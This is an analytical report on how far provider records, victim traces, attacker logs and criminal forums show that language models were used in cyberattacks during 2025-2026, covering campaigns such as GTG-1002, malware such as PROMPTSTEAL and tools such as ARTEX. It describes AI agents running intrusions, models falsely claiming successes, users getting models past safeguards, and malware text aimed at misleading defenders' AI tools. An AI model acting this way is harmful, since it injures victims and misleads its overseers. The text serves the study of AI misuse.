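The model's false claims of success must have made the investigators' work harder too, because anyone who reads its notes to find out what an attacker stole will find the same claims there. A confirmed intrusion is therefore much stronger evidence than a claim of success in a conversation, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions.

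### The dispute over the campaign

Several security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, and he saw nothing new in the attackers' methods. He thought existing defences would probably detect the tools they used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Others suspected the report was marketing, because it presented the model as capable of spying on governments.

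The complaint about evidence is fair, because Anthropic's 13-page report names no victims and lists no technical traces that other companies could use to search their own systems for the same intruders. Anthropic's private warnings may have been enough for the victims, but everyone else had to trust the company's account, and Anthropic had to correct its figure for the speed of the requests a day after publication.

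The two sides disagree less about novelty than it seems. Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and that the group's own software mostly connected them. The company considered it new that a model operated these tools against important targets with little supervision. That is compatible with Beaumont's view that ordinary defences would probably catch these tools.

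Tentler's doubt was reasonable in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete only short tasks in the AI Security Institute's tests. But an attacker with 30 targets doesn't need a reliable model, because the model can fail against most of them and still get into a few, which is roughly what Anthropic reported. In 2026, models broke through whole simulated networks by themselves. This makes it more plausible that a model did most of the work in the real attack Anthropic described, though it can't confirm a percentage for a 2025 campaign.

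Anthropic's later work answers some of the criticism. In September 2026 the company published technical traces for most of the hacking cases it described, which is an improvement because other people can look for them. It also reported that the way of working it had seen in GTG-1002 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This claim supports the earlier report but is not independent of it, because it comes from the same company reading the same kind of records.

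### The cases of 2026

The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its hacking cases show how varied the attackers have become.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they obtained, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spies (GTG-20006) | More than 20 | Email records from at least 8 organisations; more than 300,000 national identity records; software for a drone's vision system |
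| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal collective (GTG-50014) | No total given | More than a terabyte from a technology provider; data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company and thousands of customers of another |
| A group in Changsha, China (GTG-10007) | About 50 | Student data from an education company; access to a retailer's systems; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
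| A lone French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) | 42 | Access to at least 14; between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases |

Anthropic says its evidence on the Russian spies is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The spies mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and soldiers, and military drone suppliers. A person chose each target, but AI agents did much of the daily work. The agents set up phishing campaigns, watched for people who fell for them, maintained the group's malware and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. After stealing drone software, the spies spent several days reverse-engineering it, and learned who the maker's suppliers were and what it planned to release next.

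Unusually, an outside company, Microsoft, had seen part of the same operation. The spies had broken into at least three firms that run Wi-Fi for hotels so that they could attack the guests, a method Microsoft had described in July. Evidence from two companies that saw different parts of an attack is much more convincing than evidence from one, but only Anthropic has provided evidence of what Claude did.

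The ShinyHunters cases mainly show how quickly the attackers worked. The affiliates stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victim paid. One of them went from a stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an airline, the attackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also said they could control the car chargers an energy company had installed in customers' homes, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

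The Changsha group is harder to classify. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the group's AI agents collected foreign military documents and defence news on a fixed schedule, even while its members were away. Other agents searched security products for unknown flaws and reported more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Those reports may be exaggerated, as reports from GTG-1002's copies of Claude were, but the group confirmed several unknown flaws in one major security product in its own laboratory. However, two members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company, and the members' own hands-on hacking focused on victims inside China. This looks odd for a foreign intelligence operation. The members may have been working for the state, hoping to do so, or building a portfolio. A capability test could have shown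 in advance that Claude can look for flaws in software, but not that this group would use it to do so around the clock.

The hacktivist attacked European political parties, think tanks and media outlets in the spring of 2026, along with the software companies that serve them. Claude helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, and it worked on at least four websites. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Other stolen data included details of party donors and student applications, some from minors. With Claude's help, this one person then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows that other people had stolen, built a search engine for it, and put it on the dark web so that anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. The count of 14 organisations understates the harm, because most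 of the people exposed had only joined a party or sent an application.

The hacktivist, one person with stolen API keys, got into a third of the targets, while GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, got into a handful out of 30. This difference doesn't show that the hacktivist was more skilled. A think tank's website is probably a much easier target than a large technology company, and Anthropic also had another year to learn what to look for.

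Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed any of these four groups, though in the report's section on propaganda it credits one discovery to a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company. Knowing how the four groups were detected would help readers judge Anthropic's safeguards. They work reasonably well if its filters caught the Russian spies in their first week, but not if Anthropic needed a warning from another company, such as Microsoft.

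### The strongest models, and an attempt to steal one

All of these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says safeguards greatly reduce these two models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards probably explain part of this, but Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos, attackers had less time to try the newer models, and investigators can only report the misuse they find.

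The documented damage came from models below the top of the range. Attackers used models already on general sale to steal a terabyte of data and build a searchable list of political supporters. It is sensible to test whether the newest model is dangerous enough to hold back, as the most prominent tests do, but no decision about Mythos could have prevented these attacks.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who used to rob hotel booking companies, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen methods, and all of them failed.

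METR had warned that thieves might steal a model before its release. This attacker wanted access to the model rather than a copy of its files, but the attempt shows that criminals look for unreleased models. If the attempt had succeeded, the misuse would have begun before the release.

### What Google and OpenAI have seen

The tone of Google's reports changed quickly during 2026. In February, Google wrote that attackers were becoming interested in building AI agents. TechInformed reported that groups linked to North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using Google's model Gemini and other AI tools for research, choosing targets, phishing and programming. Google was also getting better at linking misuse of Gemini to real-world attacks.

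Google's report of 8 September covered activity from the second quarter of the year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack chain on a real target. However, a group with alleged links to China had turned to Gemini for help designing software to automate the first steps of a break-in. Google reported only an attempt to build this software, and shut down the accounts and other resources that the group had used.

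That case comes from provider records and involves an intention but no victim. Many of the state-linked uses of AI in the report are more ordinary, and SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* lists several. An Iranian group looked up email addresses, researched its targets and translated messages, while a Chinese group profiled important targets and asked for help when its commands failed. The Chinese group also asked for malicious software, but most of the other uses resemble those of the five groups of February 2024, so the old uses have continued alongside the new ones.

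Google's subsidiary Mandiant traced the best-known case in the September report, the theft of thousands of login details in under six hours, by investigating a victim's cloud systems. Neither SiliconANGLE nor SecurityWeek names the chatbot that the attacker used. SecurityWeek attributes the theft to a criminal group called TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected financially motivated attacker and discusses TeamPCP separately. Google's reports cover misuse of other companies' AI as well as its own, so they aren't simply a record of what people do with Gemini.

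By 16 November Google's message was very different, with the company announcing that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" (quoted in Kidwai, 2026, *Google Issues Ominous Warning*). In the same report, Google described Russian-speaking hackers running what it considered the first fully automated AI attack.

Google's two reports are consistent. The September report covered spring and early summer, so the activity in the two reports may be several months apart, and "we have not observed" meant only that Google had not seen such an attack. In July, the security firm Sysdig had already described an attack without direct human control. A reader who relied on Google alone would have believed in September that such attacks were yet to come, and in November that an era had begun, although a single case can only show that they are possible.

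Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published on the same day, describes the shift to autonomous attacks and promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini to defend against them. This commercial interest may have influenced the choice of headline, but it doesn't make the findings false.

Some statistics around the November report are easy to misread. Kidwai writes that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. Those figures count attacks on unknown flaws, whether people or AI found the flaws. In May Google reported one zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, but the monthly totals don't show how many others were developed that way.

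OpenAI's published view has changed less. In February 2026 it wrote that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a fake dating agency run from Cambodia, whose operators typed some requests to ChatGPT themselves and left other conversations to an automated chatbot. This was fraud rather than hacking, but it combined human and automated work in the same way. OpenAI's October 2025 judgement about hackers came before most of the activity in Anthropic's 2026 report, so timing may explain part of the difference between the two.

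### What a published case can prove

Before model providers published these cases, the claim that people used models to attack networks was a prediction. A provider's records are very good evidence that something has happened at least once. If Anthropic's logs record a user directing Claude inside a stranger's network, then people do use models this way, however rare the case is and whatever the company's reason for publishing it.

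Published cases are poor evidence of how common it is for a model to carry out much of an attack. Suppose a provider finds 200 cases of misuse in a year. In 180 of them the model only answers questions, and in 20 it carries out a good part of the attack. If the provider publishes the ten most notable cases, all ten may come from the 20, even though those make up only a tenth of the cases it found. Anthropic writes that AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations it describes. Because it chose the most notable operations, this finding can't be extended to misuse in general.

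Comparing reports from different years doesn't solve this, because the standard for what is notable keeps rising. A spy's request for a translation was notable in 2024 but would hardly have earned a paragraph by 2026, though SecurityWeek's list shows that spies still make such requests. The shift from chatbots to agents is surely real, since several companies with different records have noticed it, but the published cases probably make it look faster and more complete than it was.

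Showing that the model made a difference is harder still. Anthropic estimates uplift by comparing what an attacker did with what it thinks the same attack would have required without AI. For instance, it believes some of the 2026 campaigns would have needed many skilled people even a year earlier. This may well be right, but it is an expert's opinion about an attack that never took place, and there is no comparison group to test it against.

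Conversations can sometimes help show uplift, because they reveal what the user doesn't know as well as what the user gets. In 2025 Anthropic studied a seller in Britain who offered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for between $400 and $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write or repair the difficult parts without Claude. This is about as close as provider records come to showing uplift. The records show that the seller depended on Claude, but not whether the ransomware would have existed without it, since the seller might have bought a program, hired somebody or used another company's model.

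An attacker's own past might make a better comparison. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were carrying out large operations before they had agents, and other investigators have studied them for years. If a group used to attack five organisations a month and now attacks twenty with the same number of people, AI is a plausible reason. The comparison would still be imperfect, since groups also recruit, learn and buy new tools. The published cases so far mostly give current numbers, so a provider would have to combine its records with those of companies that investigate break-ins and publish the earlier numbers too.

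## Traces at victims and in malicious code

Investigators without access to the model provider's records have to rely on the victim's logs, files the attacker left behind and sometimes a server the attacker forgot to protect. From these they can often work out what the attacker took and how. It is much harder to tell whether a language model helped, and their confidence should depend on which traces they find.

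### How strong each trace is

A trace is good evidence that an attacker used AI if it would rarely appear otherwise. A malicious program that contacts a language model is strong evidence, because few people would add that connection without using it. Speed is weak evidence because an ordinary script can be just as fast.

| Trace, from strongest to weakest | What else could explain it | What it leaves open |
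|---|---|---|
| A malicious program contacts a model while it runs | A researcher built it as an experiment | Whether the model's answers made any difference |
| A server holds instructions to a model, or an AI tool's reports | Someone installed the tool but hardly used it, or was running an authorised test | Which steps the model carried out, and whether its reports are true |
| The code looks machine-written | The author writes tidily or copied someone else's code | Who or what ran the attack |
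| The intruder works very fast | An ordinary script | Almost everything about the use of AI |

The ranking covers only whether a model played some part, not how much it contributed. A model that did almost nothing useful can leave a strong trace, and an attack that a model ran from start to finish may leave no trace except its speed.

### Programs that ask a model for help

In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using a new malicious program against Ukraine. The program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, is disguised as an image generator. It queries an open-weight model, hosted by the online service Hugging Face, for commands that gather information about the computer and copy documents. It then runs whatever commands the model returns and sends the results to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malicious software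 query a language model in a real operation.

The program contains its requests to the model in plain English, so the evidence for AI use needs little interpretation. The evidence also doesn't come from Google alone, because the Ukrainian government's emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported the same program under the name LAMEHUG.

The language model contributed little to PROMPTSTEAL. A competent programmer could have written the commands it generated into the program in advance, as malware developers have done for decades. Using a model also adds a risk, because the program runs the model's answers without checking them. PROMPTSTEAL is therefore strong evidence that state hackers use language models, but it gives little reason to think they gain much from doing so.

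Google found PROMPTFLUX in the same month. This program was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was supposed to do this every hour. The copies Google examined had unfinished features and a limit on requests to Gemini, and they could not break into a network or device. Google classed the program as experimental and disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, which was possible because PROMPTFLUX depended on a Google service. Malware with all its commands built in doesn't have this weakness.

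Other programs make more substantial use of a model. QUIETVAULT, which Google saw in real operations, steals login tokens from software developers and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. As with stolen API keys, the AI provider's records may then show the victim as the user.

The security firm ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group explained how the program sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini chooses where to tap. These steps would be difficult to script in advance for every phone. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

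Finding instructions to a language model in a malicious program doesn't always show that the attacker used a model. For example, FRUITSHELL, which appears on the same Google list as PROMPTSTEAL, includes text meant to mislead the AI tools that defenders use to examine suspicious files.

### PromptLock, a false alarm

In August 2025 ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock, on the file-scanning website VirusTotal. PromptLock used a language model to write small programs that could search a Windows or Linux computer, copy its files and encrypt them.

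Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built the program as a prototype to study what such ransomware could do. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and it had no victims.

ESET correctly described what PromptLock did and warned that it looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, though such warnings tend to get less attention than the words "first AI-powered ransomware". The mistake was to treat the program as a sign of what criminals were doing. An analyst can learn everything a program can do by taking it apart, without learning who wrote it or why. PromptLock also ran on an open-weight model, so no provider had records that could have identified its makers.

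Without a victim, a program like this resembles a publicly accessible capability test. It shows that people can build AI-powered ransomware, but it is not a case of misuse. Google's November 2025 list of five malicious programs with new AI features includes PromptLock, labeled as an experimental proof of concept. At least two of the five programs, PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX, should not be counted as attacks.

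PROMPTFLUX should be treated with some of the same caution, because it was also unfinished and had no known victims. Google suspects that criminals who want money are behind it, mainly because its file names imitate software that people might download. That makes an academic experiment less likely but doesn't rule it out. Google was better placed than ESET to judge, since PROMPTFLUX used Google's own service.

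### Code that looks machine-written

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit used a flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems to let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Well-known criminals had worked together and planned to use it against many organisations at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

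Google didn't believe the criminals had used Gemini, so it relied on the code itself to judge whether they had used another model. The exploit was laid out like a textbook example and full of comments explaining how it worked. It also included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Security specialists give such scores to known flaws, but this flaw was still secret, and criminals have little reason to score the flaws they exploit. The score is probably better evidence of a model's involvement than the tidy layout, since plenty of people write tidy code.

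Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an attack. The code is good evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but a person could have found the flaw first. Google bases its claim about the discovery on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had made a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and language models are good at noticing such errors, which conventional scanning software tends to miss. People find them too, so the claim that a model helped find the flaw is plausible but less well supported.

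Google also ruled out the use of Anthropic's restricted model Mythos, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Threat Tracking Report*. If that is right, restricting Mythos could not have prevented the exploit.

Google found clearer signs of a model's work in CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Comments in the code identify parts that do nothing, probably because the attackers asked a model for filler to disguise the program and the model labelled it. A related program, LONGSTREAM, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time, which has nothing to do with its purpose. Microsoft reported similar evidence in March 2026. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* mentions emoji and chatty comments in code from a group Microsoft calls Coral Sleet.

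Traces of language models in malicious code will probably become less useful as evidence. Attackers can delete the comments a model writes, and many programs lose them anyway when the code is converted into a form that computers run directly. So many programmers now use models that machine-written code may soon reveal little about its author.

Malicious code is even weaker evidence of whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack. A person can have a model write a program and then use it by hand months later, and an agent can run a whole attack with tools that people wrote years ago. In the September 2025 espionage campaign, for example, Claude did most of the hands-on work, but the Chinese group behind the campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

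A rough calculation shows how little machine-written code helps to identify an attack run by an agent. Suppose 90 per cent of attackers who use agents have some machine-written code, and so do 60 per cent of those who do the hacking themselves. An investigator who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and then finds such code, should raise the chance of an agent from 50 per cent to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent.

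If nearly all attackers had machine-written code, finding it would not change the estimate at all.

### From a suspicion to a confirmed tool

Japanese investigators had to rely on indirect evidence in autumn 2026, when one organisation after another announced that intruders had stolen data from its web systems. An expert interviewed in ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026) said that outsiders couldn't establish whether AI was involved in any single incident, but thought it would be stranger if the attackers were not using it. A pattern across many attacks can be convincing evidence of AI use even if no individual attack provides enough evidence.

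In *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026), the security firm Cyber Security Cloud reports from its own traffic data that what seemed to be a single attacker made more than 1,200 requests from 326 internet addresses in about 40 minutes. A simple script could match that pace of about one request every two seconds. The firm considered the attacker's behaviour stronger evidence. The attacker switched between approaches and seemed to judge each response before continuing, "like an AI agent". This is better evidence than speed alone, but a skilled person with good scripts can also adapt to responses.

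On 14 October, another Japanese firm, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, concluded from victims' logs that AI was probably behind some of the attacks. Five days later, it reported in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) that it had found the AI penetration testing tool ARTEX on the infrastructure that the attacks came from. The attackers had used that infrastructure to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business. The firm then found six more attack servers that used AI and also targeted mostly Japanese companies. Eight of the companies it identified as targets had already announced data leaks.

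In this case the inference from the logs was right. Such inferences may be wrong more often than published follow-ups suggest, because a security firm has more reason to publish one when the evidence supports its first guess.

Finding an AI tool on a server doesn't prove that the server was used in an attack. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that most of the suspected servers hosted tools such as ARTEX. But some servers with ARTEX belong to researchers. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae had stronger evidence because it started from break-ins and traced them back to a server.

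### CyberStrikeAI in Japan

CyberStrikeAI is another AI platform made for authorised penetration testing. TrendAI, the business security division of the Japanese company Trend Micro, found it while examining three server environments that attackers had left exposed. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises TrendAI's findings, which illustrate how much the phrase "AI attack" can cover.

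In the first environment, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, which looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and wrote up the results. The servers held reports on at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. All the reports had the same format and came with an index of evidence, so TrendAI concluded that they were produced by the platform and were not one person's notes. This is strong evidence that AI agents did much of the work, but weaker evidence of damage, because TrendAI says only that the platform checked these organisations for weaknesses, and AI agents sometimes report successes they haven't had.

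In the second environment, a person led a 24-day campaign in August and September and used a language model to speed up planning and building tools. One victim had left the default password on a server for maps and geographic data, and lost Windows passwords, emails, and land and business records. The attacker also looked for AI services to take over, apparently to get a lot of computing power cheaply.

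The third attacker was an experienced hacker who had run at least six campaigns since January. TrendAI found signs of AI only in the tools and scripts. A person seems to have done the hacking, but an investigator with only one of those scripts might have reported an AI attack.

TrendAI doesn't know which models the attackers used, so it can't tell whether any provider had a chance to stop them. It found no evidence that the same people were behind all three operations. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) notes that the attackers got in the same ways as before, through poor settings and outdated systems exposed to the internet. According to TrendAI, attackers still have to look for such weaknesses, though they can now try thousands of possible entry points at once.

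### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

In *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, Microsoft researchers Maniath and Jasmin (2026) examine a break-in at an unnamed internet provider from the victim's side. Seven minutes after the first command Microsoft could recover, the intruder was searching customer records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes, the intruder had planted tools for controlling three more servers.

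Those times start from the first recovered command, so they may leave out earlier preparation. A person with scripts ready could also take over three similar servers in 13 minutes. But the intruder also worked on several tasks at once and responded quickly to each failure by switching accounts, repairing tools or finding another route through the network. Both behaviors make the use of AI more likely.

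The best evidence of AI use came from outside the victim's systems. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the compromised servers were communicating with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control panel. Without the panel, Microsoft would have had only the intruder's speed and behaviour as evidence. But Microsoft said even this link "doesn't show how each action was performed", or how the operator and the AI divided the work.

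Microsoft's monitoring data confirmed the commands, file changes and database searches in an attack on an internet provider, according to Nexo Causal's *Microsoft descreve invasão a provedor de internet com apoio de IA* (2026). Microsoft inferred the use of AI from the quick changes that followed failures. It concluded that AI had helped with parts of the attack, but that the evidence did not establish that the attack was fully autonomous.

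Microsoft also found seven similar break-ins, at organisations including a government body, a national rail operator and a university. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that the intruders labelled their tasks in similar ways, wrote commands in a similar style and retried quickly after failures. Microsoft could not link all seven to one operator or to CyberStrikeAI. Such habits used to help investigators recognise a particular group. If many groups now use the same AI tools, the habits may come from the tool, and two unrelated groups could look like one.

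Withdrawing CyberStrikeAI may not help much. The Chinese security company ThreatBook, which had acquired the tool in September 2026, discontinued the open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. By then, the operator in the internet provider case had replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified copy of ARTEX.

### Why many attacks look ordinary

Much of attackers' use of models happens outside the victim's systems. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists uses such as researching flaws, polishing phishing emails, correcting malicious code and summarising data. The group Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet uses AI to get hired by companies, keep the job and misuse the access that comes with it. The employer sees a good application and then an employee logging in with a valid password.

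An agent inside the victim's network may be no easier to recognise. The medical supplier's logs would show a valid login and some database searches. If the gang told the agent to work slowly, its speed would not be a clue either.

Investigators may also have little reason to check whether an attacker used a language model. A company whose customer records were stolen needs to know how the intruder got in, what they took and whether they are still in its systems. It has to change the same passwords and fix the same flaws whether or not a model was involved. Many attacks that used AI are presumably recorded as ordinary break-ins because nobody paid investigators to check.

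Victims may also blame AI for an attack that did not involve it. For example, a company may find this less embarrassing than admitting that it left a default password on its server.

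## What attackers leave behind: logs, criminal forums and court records

Attackers know whether they used a language model, even when their victims can only guess. Some reveal it by leaving files exposed, some talk about it on criminal forums, and others have their computers seized by police. This evidence is independent of what providers choose to publish and what victims' systems recorded. It also includes many failed attempts, which rarely appear in reports of successful attacks.

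### Conversation logs on attackers' machines

AI programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a log of the user's requests on the user's own computer. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected such logs from attackers who had exposed them online by mistake. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that some of these attackers used models to write malicious software, some to run larger criminal operations, and many to look for flaws in other people's software.

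The search for flaws is the hardest of these to judge, because Talos counts bug bounty research, in which companies pay people to report flaws, as part of it. Even a complete log may not show whether the user meant to report a flaw or sell it to a gang.

Unlike a provider's records, logs from an attacker's machine can show the use of several companies' models. After attacks on at least five South Korean lenders in autumn 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike described this kind of use. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker used the AI penetration testing tool ARTEX with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and xAI, in separate Claude Code sessions.

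Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a case from the Talos collection. A French-speaking hacker, whom Talos takes to be a novice or intermediate software developer, used an AI tool to build an automated system for stealing passwords through a serious flaw that was already public. The hacker scanned 9,180 machines and took passwords and source code from 54 systems, about 0.6 per cent of the number scanned.

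Talos also found that safeguards gave little protection, since most of these users got the models to comply.

The collection of logs probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are, because people who are refused may give up and leave only a short log, while those who get help may continue for weeks. The logs also come from people careless enough to expose them, who may be less skilled than the average attacker, although Talos found some very capable ones among them.

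### Does skill still matter?

Biasini reports that a user's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with a model. Novices produced malicious programs that worked but did little, and struggled to improve them. Advanced users built capabilities that Talos calls "astonishing". Experienced hackers' gains included automated searches for zero-days, according to Axios.

Anthropic, by contrast, says that a sophisticated attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker, and that technical skill no longer separated high-risk from low-risk users among the 832 accounts it studied.

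Part of the difference probably comes from how the two companies chose their cases. Talos started with users and looked at what they achieved, whereas Anthropic, in its published reports, starts with notable attacks and looks at who carried them out. If 900 novices and 100 experts used models, and 2 per cent of the novices and 20 per cent of the experts managed a serious attack, there would be 18 attacks by novices and 20 by experts. A study of the users would correctly find that experts were ten times as likely to succeed, while a study of the 38 attacks would correctly find that novices carried out almost half of them.

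This can't be the whole explanation, because the 832 accounts included more than the notable cases. The two companies may also mean different things by skill. Anthropic treats orchestration, or directing models well, as separate from technical skill. Talos credits its advanced users with "pushing the models" to produce complex results, which sounds like orchestration. Talos might therefore count someone who directs agents well but knows little about networks as skilled, while Anthropic might not.

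Talos's comparison also does not show who gained most from AI. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the novices and 15 per cent of the experts would have managed a serious attack without a model. The model would then have made novices 20 times as likely to succeed and experts only a third more likely, even though experts still succeeded far more often. To measure who gained most, researchers would need to know what the same people could do before they had the model, which the logs rarely record.

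The answer may also change with each generation of models. In *Shields up*, Cisco, which owns Talos, predicts that the newest models will dramatically lower the skill needed for some kinds of attack if they become widely available. The logs record only what people managed with the models they had at the time.

### The market for criminal chatbots

In 2023 sellers on criminal forums began advertising chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. They usually presented these as models without safeguards, often claiming they had been retrained on hacking material. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reviews two early studies of this market. In 2023 Lin and colleagues examined 212 services that offered models with their safeguards removed, and found that all relied on just eight underlying services. In the other study, researchers examined 160 forum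 threads and found that most of the discussion was about getting mainstream models to misbehave, and that hardly anyone had successfully adopted a custom-made criminal chatbot.

Hughes and colleagues, who work with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, reached much the same conclusion from a far larger collection. Forum members asked for free access to criminal chatbots and speculated about the future of hacking, but they seldom described doing anything useful with the chatbots. In 2024, the self-described developers of one well-known product announced that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran on GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of GPT-3. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, so this admission is more believable than an advertisement.

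Cisco Talos saw growing use of uncensored, jailbroken and purpose-built criminal models for phishing, malicious software and other crimes, according to a press release carried by Zawya. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, but the observation may still be right. Hughes and colleagues measured discussion of criminal chatbots instead, and found that it had declined since early 2024.

A decline in discussion is difficult to interpret, because people may stop asking about a method either when it fails or when they have it working. Hughes and colleagues took a decline in threads about using AI to mass-produce web articles as a possible sign of success, but they treat the criminal chatbots as a failure even though the trend looks similar. Forum members had earlier reported successes with the articles and exchanged methods, whereas they mostly complained about the chatbots or asked for free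 copies. That makes the interpretation reasonable, but it depends on reading the threads as well as counting them.

### How much criminals talk about AI

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest forum study. It covers 373,024 posts and comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large forum on the anonymity network Tor. The researchers searched for 32 AI-related expressions, and 1,102 of the posts and comments (0.3 per cent) contained at least one.

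| Subject of the community | Posts and comments that mention AI | Share of all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Fraud methods and refund scams | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fake identity documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |
| Fraud against banks | 3 | 0.05% |

Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT came out. The names of criminal chatbots appeared 109 times in eight years, compared with 375 times for ChatGPT.

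AI comes up in about one in a hundred posts and comments on hacking, and far less often elsewhere, so Sundriyal and colleagues' claim that it "saturates" the communities where criminals exchange knowledge is too strong. They have better evidence that AI has become ordinary in the hacking community, where posts about it get no more replies than other posts. In the communities that deal in stolen cards, a typical AI post drew eight comments, compared with four for a typical post on other subjects. The researchers attribute the difference to novelty.

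A search for AI terms misses anyone who uses a model without mentioning it, such as a fraudster who has ChatGPT polish a message and then asks the forum about something else. It can also count people who are only discussing the news. The table therefore indicates where people talk about AI, but it can't show how many frauds involved a model. The collection also ends six months before ARTEX was released.

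### What forum members think of it

Hughes and colleagues covered a shorter period that ended later, from November 2022 to July 2026, and paid more attention to what people wrote. They searched a database of more than 100 million posts and messages for threads containing words such as "Claude", "prompt" or "model". This produced 97,895 threads up to December 2025 and 175,290 once they added the first half of 2026. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the earlier threads in detail, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

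The researchers also tried using a language model to sort the threads. About eight in ten of the threads it selected were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong category. It tended to select long debates about AI programming and missed more common uses that it hadn't been told to look for. The researchers concluded that random samples gave a more accurate picture, so they based their main findings on reading those samples.

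Much of what the researchers read on criminal forums was sceptical. Experienced programmers said that models saved them time on routine code, but that users had to understand programming to notice mistakes. Beginners generally did better with the ready-made programs that criminals have shared for years. When one member posted instructions for making malicious software with an AI model, another replied that security analysts would have little trouble with malware like that. The researchers found no credible account, up to the end of 2025, of anyone using a model to find a new flaw.

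The forum members who gained most from AI ran romance scams, fake social media accounts and ad-funded websites filled with machine-written articles. They were not really hackers. Their businesses already depended on automation and made very little from each victim or page, so cheap text was useful to them. Even they complained that everyone else had the same tools and that profits were falling, and some romance scammers thought they were losing customers to chatbots.

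From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Claude for ordinary programming, much as legitimate companies did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Members often started threads because they had finished an AI-assisted project but couldn't make money from it. Some members used agents, mostly for dull administrative work and running fake accounts.

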